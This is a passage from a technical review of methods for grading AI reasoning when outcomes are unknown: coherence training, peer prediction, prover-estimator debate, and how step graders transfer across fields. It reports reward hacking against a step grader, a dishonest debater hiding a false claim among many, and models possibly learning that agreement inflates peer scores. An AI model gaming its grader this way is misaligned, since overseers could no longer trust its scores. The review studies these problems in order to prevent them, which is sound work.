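He and his colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three instructions. The models forecast real events, took positions on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and predicted from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a machine-learning conference would accept it. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief at each stage. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. When two copies of a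 model debated instead, none of the forecasting slopes was clearly different from zero.

In forecasting, slopes further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. Forecasters with a slope near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with a slope around 0.04 did worse. The study didn't establish this link for paper review, which the researchers attribute to noise in acceptance decisions. ChangeMyView has no correct answers, so the link couldn't be tested there. The evidence that the score tracks accuracy therefore comes only from forecasting, where the researchers could already score outcomes reliably.

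A model that never changes its beliefs gets a perfect score of zero. So does a model that raises every belief by ten points, since a uniform shift changes only the constant, not the slope. He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective, but training on it alone could teach a model to ignore evidence. A positive slope can also be a good sign if the model's first guesses were too cautious and reasoning made them suitably confident. And because the slope describes a whole batch of questions, a developer can't use it to identify which step to correct.

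Noise in the measured beliefs distorts the slope too. Suppose the judge reads a starting belief of 60% as 70%. The error makes the starting belief look higher and the change that follows look lower, which pulls the slope down. If the errors at each stage are independent, a perfectly rational reasoner would get a slope of

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true starting beliefs + variance of the errors).

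If true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the slope is −0.01/0.0725, or about −0.14. This is larger in magnitude than any of the three averages above, so noise could hide a good deal of entrenchment.

Akke and colleagues corrected for this problem when they studied models choosing chemistry experiments. The corrected slopes were still negative, so the models overreacted to new results instead of sticking to their first views. Both findings could be right, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning on their own, while Akke and colleagues gave models new data in every round.

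### Training models to be coherent

Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise sets of related forecasts. For each question, GPT-5.1 searched the web and made separate forecasts for that question and roughly six related ones. The trained model then read all of GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning and gave new probabilities. Training rewarded it for accuracy on the original questions and penalised contradictions and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

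| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest mathematical repair | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The contradictions column covers answers that should add up to 100%. Penalising contradictions made the forecasts more coherent but not more accurate. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from learning from outcomes while reading the reasoning. Training on outcomes alone also removed about half the contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes also reduced contradictions without targeting them.

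More encouragingly for questions that never resolve, the model's Brier score improved by 20% on the opposites of the original questions, which training never scored against outcomes. Coherence may have improved the ungraded answers by tying them to the graded ones, or the model may have learned to forecast better in general. Opposites are also the easiest case, because the probability of each is exactly one minus that of the original, whereas a congestion charge's ten-year effect is much less closely related to first-year traffic.

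A model trained mainly for coherence can stop tracking the truth. Dragonevskiy trained a small model on true and false facts while penalising it for any profit a trader could make from its contradictions. The trader's median profit from trading on a claim and its opposite fell from 0.24 per unit staked to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's probabilities became coherent either by all moving to 50% or by becoming extreme and agreeing with one another regardless of the facts.

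Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers largely fixed this. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and average accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the trader. With a larger model, one of four runs still collapsed. Training therefore seems to need some questions with known answers, even if a developer mainly wants to train on questions without them.

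Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tried to stop a model's beliefs from changing without a reason. They asked the model the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. The model received no new evidence between answers, so the experiment can't show whether the training would also make it slower to respond to evidence.

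### Scoring forecasters against one another

Another way to grade a question without an outcome is to compare people's answers. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters try to predict one another's forecasts. Two teams might estimate the effect of the congestion charge separately and lose points for the squared gap between their answers. A team that expects the other to study the evidence carefully does best by doing the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

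Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to predict one another's forecasts and others to predict outcomes under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. The study had to use questions that resolved in order to measure accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging which questions are most informative. A city could use the method to decide which short-run question about the charge deserves the most weight.

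Honest answers are an equilibrium in reciprocal scoring, meaning no team gains by being the only one to change its answer. But so is any other number the teams settle on. If each team expects the other to copy the headline figure from a consultant's report, both get a perfect score by copying it.

Peer prediction has the same weakness, even though it was designed for people who hold private information. Suppose two reviewers each read a traffic study and report whether it seems sound. Half of these studies are good. A good study seems sound to each reviewer 80% of the time, and a bad one 20% of the time. The chance that the second reviewer finds the study sound is therefore 68% if the first does (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 32% if the first finds it weak. The scorer converts each reviewer's report into the matching forecast, then computes the forecast's Brier score against the other reviewer's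 report.

If the second reviewer is honest, a first reviewer who finds the study sound has an expected penalty of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both collude by always saying "sound" without reading anything, each gets a penalty of (0.68 − 1)² = 0.10, which is lower than they would get by being honest.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

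score = log(actual share / typical predicted share),

with additional points for accurate predictions. If 30% of economists think the charge will fail but the typical prediction was 20%, those economists earn log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The other 70% earn log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so each expects their real view to be the one the group underestimates. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large group with shared starting beliefs, this makes honesty an equilibrium. The method can reward a well-informed minority, but it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

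*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to language models. Across 85 domains, larger Llama models scored higher than smaller ones, and scores rose with accuracy, even though the "expert" in the scoring was a much smaller model. This is evidence that peer scores can rank existing models. Training models on these scores is riskier, because they could learn that agreement raises their scores, and copies of one model are likely to share errors. *Probability Contracts* (2026) measures such errors separately from disagreement, but it needs tasks whose exact answers are known. When using real questions, developers could include some that will resolve, without letting the models know which ones, and check whether the models that agree most are also the most accurate.

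### Breaking a claim into parts that people can judge

In AI debate, two models argue and a person judges a small part of the argument. One model might break a claim about the congestion charge into smaller claims, then break one of those down further, until the person can check a single detail. But a dishonest model can hide a mistake among many plausible claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two primes. A model argues that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Its opponent can prove with a quick test that a factor exists but can't find which range it is in, so it can't identify the false claim.

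In prover-estimator debate, which the team first proposed in 2025, one model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to those claims and doesn't have to find the mistake.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives it a probability.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
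3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. The prover gains points if these show an error in the direction it named and loses points if they show the opposite.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and that judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gives 70% to "traffic will stay lower for ten years". The prover calls this too high and splits the claim into three that must all hold: drivers respond to the fee, the council keeps it, and population growth doesn't cancel the gain. If the estimator treats these as independent and gives them 80%, 90% and 90%, their combined probability is about 65%. The prover then gains about 0.05 on average, before the protocol adjusts the stakes for the round.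 The debate thus checks the estimates for coherence, but the check ends in a human judgment instead of only comparing the model's numbers with one another.

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover that knows the answers to all its claims can secure a minimum average score against any estimator, provided its argument is stable. Second, for any prover that is frequently wrong, some estimator with only moderately more computation can keep its average score below that minimum. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium and the assumptions hold, the prover answers correctly on almost all questions. The guarantee applies to averages, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

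An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't greatly change its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies find a drug works, because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs ten conditions to hold, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be overturned 10% of the time, so ρ is 10.

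Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With three levels of splitting, developers would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to get a useful signal in the first case and 10³ = 1,000 in the second. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it would rule out some sound policy analysis.

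The 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem, which defined stability incorrectly. It is theoretical and reports no experiments. Language models have debated under other rules with some promising results, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but those experiments don't test this protocol. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one needs access to the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

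For the congestion charge, the hardest assumption to meet is that a checkable argument exists for either "yes" or "no", because no argument can establish today what traffic will do in ten years. The protocol works better for a claim such as "the available studies make a lasting fall more likely than not", because people can check what each study measured and whether its city resembles theirs. The resulting label would describe what the evidence supports, as a label for a judgment step should, but any mistake that the human judges share would carry over into it.

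## Whether graders trained on these labels work on new questions and in new fields

Expert panels and resolved outcomes can provide labels for only a small share of the steps a model writes. A hospital might get its chest physicians to label a few thousand steps, while a model in training can write millions. A step grader has to grade the rest, so its usefulness depends on how well it grades unlabelled steps. These can differ from the labelled ones in four ways.

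| What changes | Example for a grader trained on lung-clot cases |
|---|---|
| The question | It grades reasoning about a new patient with sudden breathlessness |
| The field | It grades an analysis of a congestion charge |
| The model being trained | It grades a model whose habits have changed since the physicians labelled its steps |
| The wait for an answer | It grades a thirty-year forecast after learning from scans that took an hour |

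Results on new questions are the most reassuring. The medical grader trained for MedPRMBench, for example, caught about three-quarters of the planted errors in questions that weren't in its training data. Graders do better when the new questions resemble the ones they were trained on. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a grader on questions about images but left out one collection of geometry problems. The grader's errors centred on zero for new questions from a collection used in training, but were substantially larger for the geometry problems.

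AlphaBet and the RLVB agents also improved on tests they hadn't trained on. Those tests measured models that received feedback, so a grader's ability to give good feedback on new questions and in new fields has to be tested separately.

### Mathematics graders outside mathematics

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics graders on multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects. A small language model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the lowest score the grader gave any of its steps. The table shows, for two of the graders, how many percentage points of accuracy this weighting added over a plain majority vote.

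| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Each subject had about 150 questions, so a gain of one point is only one or two questions. Overall, though, the graders clearly helped in subjects that involve calculation and made almost no difference in the others.

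Zeng and colleagues then retrained a mathematics grader on 5,750 other questions from the same 14 subjects. The new grader, VersaPRM, beat the mathematics graders in every subject, and in law it improved on the majority vote by 7.9%. To check whether it had merely learned the exam's format, the researchers trained one grader on the mathematics questions alone and another on a random mix of the same size. The grader trained on the mix did better even on mathematics, so variety in the training questions seems to matter. But VersaPRM was trained on every subject in the test, so its success shows transfer only to new questions in familiar fields.

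The labels came from a larger language model, which looked for the first bad step in each of 84,098 solutions. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample from 30 questions by hand. They agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had failed. When they repeated the labelling without the correct answers or the written definitions of good and bad steps, agreement fell to 7% on the solutions that had passed and 62% on those that had failed. Because the answers and definitions were removed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. For a long-range forecast, a developer could supply only the definitions, since the correct answer isn't known yet.

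The definitions given to the labelling model suit judgments poorly because they count a step as bad if checking it would take significant effort. Checking "This patient has roughly a 30% chance of a clot" takes a lot of effort, so a grader trained on such labels could learn to reject judgment steps in general.

### Grading the link between one step and the next

*ContextPRM* (2025) describes a grader designed to depend less on subject knowledge. Its labels focus on whether each step makes sense given the step before, which is a looser kind of coherence than requiring probabilities to be consistent with one another. The grader sees only the question, the previous step and the current step.

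The team used GPT-4o-mini to relabel VersaPRM's training solutions by this standard and found an earlier error than before in 43% of them. In nine subjects far from mathematics, the resulting grader improved on a majority vote by 6.5% on average, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM and about 0.5% for mathematics graders. On mathematics, it did 2.2% worse than VersaPRM. The new labels and the narrower view each helped only slightly when used alone.

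The same team also trained graders on one subject at a time, which is a better test of whether they work in new fields. A grader trained only on psychology gained 3.6% on average across the test subjects, and one trained only on philosophy gained 3.4%. Both beat VersaPRM's 2.7%, although VersaPRM was trained on all 14 subjects. Graders trained only on physics or only on history gained less, at 1.7% and 1.2%. *ContextPRM* attributes the difference to how much each subject relies on logic versus facts.

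That explanation may be incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, a solution wrongly claims that the body needs biotin to break down fatty acids. VersaPRM gave the step a score of 0.98 and the new grader gave it 0.01. The claim followed naturally from the previous step, so the new grader was using factual knowledge as well as logic. The new grader's limited context could also cause problems in a long diagnosis. If step 2 establishes that a patient has just had surgery and step 6 estimates the risk of a clot, the grader won't have that information when it scores step 6 unless step 5 repeats it.

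### Whole-answer graders do as well outside mathematics

VersaPRM and its successor both grade steps, but developers might do better without a step grader. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four graders built from the same language model and trained on solutions to the same questions. Two judged each step, and the other two judged the whole solution and had learned only from whether final answers were right. In each pair, one grader gave a score immediately and the other wrote a critique first.

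On mathematics, the results broadly matched earlier work. Among graders that gave an immediate score, the step grader beat the whole-answer grader. Writing a critique helped both graders and put the whole-answer grader slightly ahead.

Across the 14 subjects, the whole-answer grader that wrote critiques did best overall, the step grader that wrote critiques did worst, and the two immediate graders performed about equally well. The whole-answer grader that wrote critiques also did best on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat the step grader that wrote critiques on solutions from one model and roughly tied with it on solutions from another.

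Whole-answer graders still use the reasoning. They did much worse when Lee and colleagues replaced the middle of mathematical solutions with steps from other solutions, so they had not simply memorised which answers were right. They were trained without labels on individual steps, but outside mathematics those labels seem to have added nothing.

One likely reason is that grading errors accumulate over long solutions. Suppose a step grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and one rejected step is enough to fail a solution. It would pass about 90% of sound five-step solutions but only 45% of sound forty-step ones.

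Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for graders that multiply their step scores. Let u_t be the correct probability for step t and û_t the grader's estimate. The error in the logarithm of the product is then

Σ (log û_t − log u_t).

If the errors at different steps are independent and have variance σ², the expected squared total is at least σ²T for a solution with T steps. Errors at neighbouring steps may partly cancel, which lowers the bound to

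(σ² − 2kρ)T.

Here k is the maximum number of steps apart two errors can be and still be related, and ρ limits how strongly they cancel. The bound still grows with length if σ² > 2kρ.

For whole-answer graders, the theorem gives a limit that doesn't depend on length. But it assumes that the variance of their error doesn't grow with length, and a long argument may be harder to judge as a whole too. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Across subjects, longer solutions went with smaller gains for the step grader that wrote critiques (a correlation of −0.61), but there was almost no correlation for the immediate step grader (−0.06). For the two whole-answer graders, longer solutions went with larger gains.

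Long solutions also leave more room to recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error, 15.3% of the cases contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Step graders did particularly badly on these, and larger step graders did worse than smaller ones. The graders had learned to treat everything after the first error as wrong. Scoring each probability separately, as AlphaBet's training does, would avoid this problem and the multiplication of errors.

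The other likely reason is noise in machine-made step labels. Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in OpenAI's mathematics data. The immediate step grader got much worse, while the one that wrote critiques held up well. They didn't run this test outside mathematics. There they used VersaPRM's labels, roughly a quarter of which may be wrong.

The step grader that wrote critiques seems to have failed outside mathematics for a related reason. It learned from critiques by a stronger model, and the team kept a critique only if its verdicts on the steps matched the labels. A critique of a long solution has many verdicts to match, so the filter removed most of the long examples. The grader was therefore trained mainly on short solutions, while the test included long ones. This may not be the full explanation, because relabelling the steps and loosening the filter kept more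 critiques but did not improve the results.

Developers can avoid machine-made step labels by learning step scores from final answers alone. Jia and colleagues do this by combining a grader's error estimates p_t into one prediction about the whole solution:

prediction = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t proportional to e^(p_t/α).

The most suspicious steps get the most weight, and a smaller α makes the weighting more extreme. When the team used only the most suspicious step, the grader stopped giving meaningful scores to any step except the last. The method has worked on mathematics, but it assumes that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong.

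Lee and colleagues' results are a good reason not to spend money on cheap step labels when final answers are plentiful. They matter less where step labels are most attractive, as with thirty-year forecasts. The whole-answer graders were trained to pick right answers, which is exactly what the tests measured, but for those forecasts there are no right answers to train on.

### Practising on planning puzzles and logic

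Better labels are available in artificial tasks, where a program can check every step. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated almost a million labelled steps from puzzles such as stacking blocks, running a lift and moving parcels between cities. Planning software found the best solution from each position, so they could give each possible move one of five labels.

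| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| Impossible under the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Will have to be undone | 0.5 |
| Works, but wastes effort | 0.75 |
| Best available | 1 |

These labels measure how good a choice is, not only whether it is allowed, so they are closer to judgment than "correct" and "incorrect" are. The researchers translated the moves into English and added them to ordinary mathematics training data. They then tested how well graders found the first error in solutions from several fields. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a grader both finds errors and accepts sound solutions.

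| Grader and mathematics data | Medicine, without and with puzzles | Five fields outside mathematics, without and with puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, human labels | 23.9 → 30.0 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Llama, human labels | 24.0 → 35.5 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen, rollout labels | 2.1 → 9.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |

Training on the puzzles helped every grader, even though none of the puzzles involved medicine. The graders also did far better on a type of puzzle the researchers had left out of training, with scores of 79 to 90. Pisano and Navigli read 100 examples and concluded that the new graders were better at noticing when a solution was based on a misunderstanding of the problem, such as a constraint that wasn't there. Part of the gain might come simply from more training data, since the comparison graders trained on less. A score of 35.5 in medicine is still too low for developers to want to train against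 the grader.

The form of the labels also mattered. When Pisano and Navigli kept OpenAI's "neutral" labels separate from "correct" and trained the grader to predict a number, its average score outside mathematics was 27.6, compared with 21.4 for an existing grader that merged the two. This modestly supports using graded labels where the truth has more than two levels.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) took a similar approach with formal logic. They started from a proof that a program had verified, changed one step, and recalculated the later steps as if the false step were true. The program confirmed that the changed step didn't follow from the earlier ones. The resulting arguments go wrong at one known point and then continue sensibly, as many bad analyses do.

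Training on these examples helped a grader choose better answers to logic questions, raising the average for solutions by a Llama model from 52.8% to 59.1%. Transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, the score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 after 20,000 examples, a result Chi and Wang call preliminary. A Llama grader of the same size trained on human mathematics labels and planning puzzles scored 49.3.

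All these tests, including the ones in law, philosophy and medicine, use questions with known right answers. A grader does well by finding errors, such as a false claim about a vitamin or a constraint that isn't in the question. The results are evidence that the ability to find errors transfers between fields, but not that judgment does, since no test requires a grader to decide whether 30% was a better estimate than 40%. To test that, researchers could train a grader on probability labels from one field, have it choose between competing estimates in another, and compare the Brier scores of the estimates it chooses with those it rejects.

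### Keeping up with the model being trained

A model's output changes during training, partly in response to the grader. If the grader mistakenly gives high grades to confident wording, the model will use more of it, and grades that were accurate at the start will become too generous. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured whether this happened to a grader during training on mathematics.

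Their grader is a language model with about 26 billion parameters that estimates whether a final answer is correct without seeing the answer key. The researchers averaged its estimates over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", because language models tend to favour one position. They then adjusted each estimate p with the formula

r = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b),

where σ turns log odds back into a probability. They chose a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. An estimate of 90% becomes about 85%, and one of 50% becomes about 36%. After that, they left the formula alone.

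They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps with different rewards and tested them on 500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated grader | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The ordinary judge was the language model the researchers had built their grader from, and they applied the same adjustment procedure to it. Over the 25,600 solutions written during training, the calibrated grader had a calibration error of 0.074 and the ordinary judge 0.141. The calibrated grader's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, so the model wasn't learning to inflate its grades. This is encouraging, given how quickly training against a step grader led to reward hacking in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments. But it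 was one short run with a small model and a much larger grader, and the grades were for final answers.

The grader can also estimate which step contains the first error. On ProcessBench, it scored 77.2 at this, against 72.2 for a dedicated step grader, although it had never been trained on step labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested the steps it identified in 800 failed solutions by having the small model restart just before or just after them. The model reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted before the step and 6.9% of the time when it restarted after. Restarting before or after a randomly chosen step made no real difference.

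The grader was less well calibrated on hard problems. In another experiment, which used only the 1,758 problems that the small model had solved at most three times in eight attempts, the grader gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. Training with the grader still raised accuracy on the test problems to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key, a difference small enough to be chance.

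The change in difficulty may explain much of the overconfidence. Of the labelled answers used for the adjustment, 36% were correct. Suppose a solution in that group looks convincing enough to justify a 50% probability of being correct. The starting odds are 0.36/0.64 = 0.56, so its appearance must raise them by a factor of about 1.8 to reach even odds. Only 17% of the answers to the hard problems were correct, so the starting odds there are 0.17/0.83 = 0.20, and the same appearance justifies a probability of only about 27%. A grader calibrated on patients from a general practice could go wrong for the same reason in a specialist clinic, where many more of the patients have the disease.

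On hard problems, the step estimates were most useful when combined with the answer key. The answer key alone provides no training signal when all eight attempts at a problem fail, which happened in 42% to 51% of groups during that run. The researchers gave failed attempts partial credit for the share of the solution before the estimated first error. Accuracy reached 75.7%, the highest of the hard-problem runs, though not clearly better than with the answer key alone.

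Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the adjustment they had fitted on mathematics to answers in other fields.

| Test | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Correct when the original estimate was above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 14 subjects | 0.096 | 0.074 | 94% |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 76% |
| Writing code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 74% |

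The adjustment improved the grader in all four fields, but its error on code was still large. The same procedure made the ordinary judge worse in every field. With 100 labelled code answers, the researchers reduced the grader's error on code to 0.090.

They explain the failure on code by saying that someone who reads a program without running it can miss the unusual input that breaks it. But missing information doesn't have to cause overconfidence. A well-calibrated grader would have given those answers about 74%. Diagnosis and forecasting always involve missing information, so results on code may predict how graders perform there better than results on the exam questions do.

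Graders that learn from rollouts have a further difficulty, because their labels depend on which model finishes the solutions. Qiao and colleagues split the grader's error into two parts:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Here r is the grader's score, q₁ is the success rate of the model that produced the labels, and q₂ is that of the model now using the grader. If a strong model succeeds from a step 80% of the time and a weak one 50%, a grader that perfectly reproduces the strong model's labels will overrate the step by 30 percentage points for the weak one. The researchers found such overrating when a weaker model completed the remaining steps, and it was worse on unfamiliar problems. A label based on the posterior probability avoids this problem, because the chance of a clot given an X-ray doesn't depend on who reads the X-ray next.

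### Graders that report their own reliability

A grader would be safer to use in a new field if it also indicated how far to trust each score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, built a grader called BetaPRM that gives a range of plausible scores. The range follows a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 described by its average μ and its concentration κ. Its standard deviation is

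√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

Suppose two steps both get an average score of 75%, one with κ = 4 and the other with κ = 100. The standard deviation is about 19 percentage points for the first, so its score is little more than a guess, and about 4 points for the second.

The grader learned from rollouts, with 16 attempts from each step. Ordinary training treats 12 successes out of 16 as a label of exactly 75%, although another 16 attempts might give 10 or 14. BetaPRM instead learns to make the observed count likely:

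P(K successes in N) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β)/B(α, β).

Here α = μκ, β = (1 − μ)κ, C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from N, and B is a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The more confident a grader is in a wrong prediction, the larger its penalty.

Li and colleagues used the grader to choose among 16 solutions to mathematics and reasoning questions with images, marking down solutions with many uncertain steps. It beat an ordinary step grader by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. They also used its uncertainty to decide when to stop writing new solutions. The model stops once a pessimistic score for the leading solution is higher than an optimistic score for every rival. Until then, it goes back to a doubtful step in a rival solution and tries again from there. This method used up to 34% less text than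 always writing 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate.

The extra number helps on questions with known answers. It is less clear how much it would help in a new field, because the grader learns to estimate its reliability from familiar questions too and could give wrong scores with high confidence on unfamiliar ones. The number also measures uncertainty about the score rather than about the world, so a grader can be very confident that 30% is the right estimate for a clot even though the clot itself remains uncertain.

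Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, uses several graders, and a separate network learns which of them to trust for each step. The method then shifts weight toward the lower scores by multiplying each grader's weight by e^(−r/β₂), where r is the grader's score and β₂ sets the strength of the shift. If three equally trusted graders give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and β₂ is 0.2, the combined score is about 0.59 instead of the plain average of 0.70. The reduction grows as the graders disagree more. They report more accurate scores and better choices of answers on questions with images.

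Lowering a doubtful score makes sense when the score measures the quality of a step, since it keeps the model from earning reward for something the graders don't understand. It would be a mistake if the graders were estimating the probability of a clot, because lowering the estimate from 30% to 20% isn't cautious when the patient may need treatment. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the graders share.

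### Questions that resolve late or never

There is the least evidence for the kinds of questions on which Ought most wanted to use step-level feedback. The experiments on law, medicine, planning and code all used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting questions covered at most 90 days, and AlphaBet's tests fell within three months. None of these studies trained a grader on questions that resolve soon and then tested it on questions that take years.

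Two results are indirectly relevant. Training on several dates helped AlphaBet most on forecasts made more than two weeks before resolution, and Yuan and colleagues' model improved on the opposites of its training questions without being scored on them. But two weeks is much shorter than thirty years, and an opposite question resolves at the same time as the original.

A grader trained on questions about the next few months may also learn to give high scores to forecasts of no change, because most things stay as they are over that time. Suppose a law has a 2% chance of repeal in any three-month period. The chance that it is still in force is 98% after one quarter, but about 9% (0.98¹²⁰) after thirty years, or 120 quarters. A grader that still gave high scores to forecasts of no change over thirty years would be badly wrong, much as the mathematics grader was when the problems got harder.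 For hard mathematics, Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers, but those labels don't exist for thirty-year forecasts.

Researchers could test a grader on old forecasts by training it on questions from 2005 that resolved within a year, then checking how well it grades forecasts made in 2005 about 2025. The underlying language model would have to be trained only on text written before 2006, because later text would reveal the outcomes. Long-run outcomes also tend to be correlated, since one financial crisis can decide hundreds of economic forecasts. If the scores of 500 such forecasts had an average pairwise correlation of 0.1, their mean would be about as informative as the mean of roughly ten independent scores (500/(1 + 499 × 0.1) ≈ 9.8).
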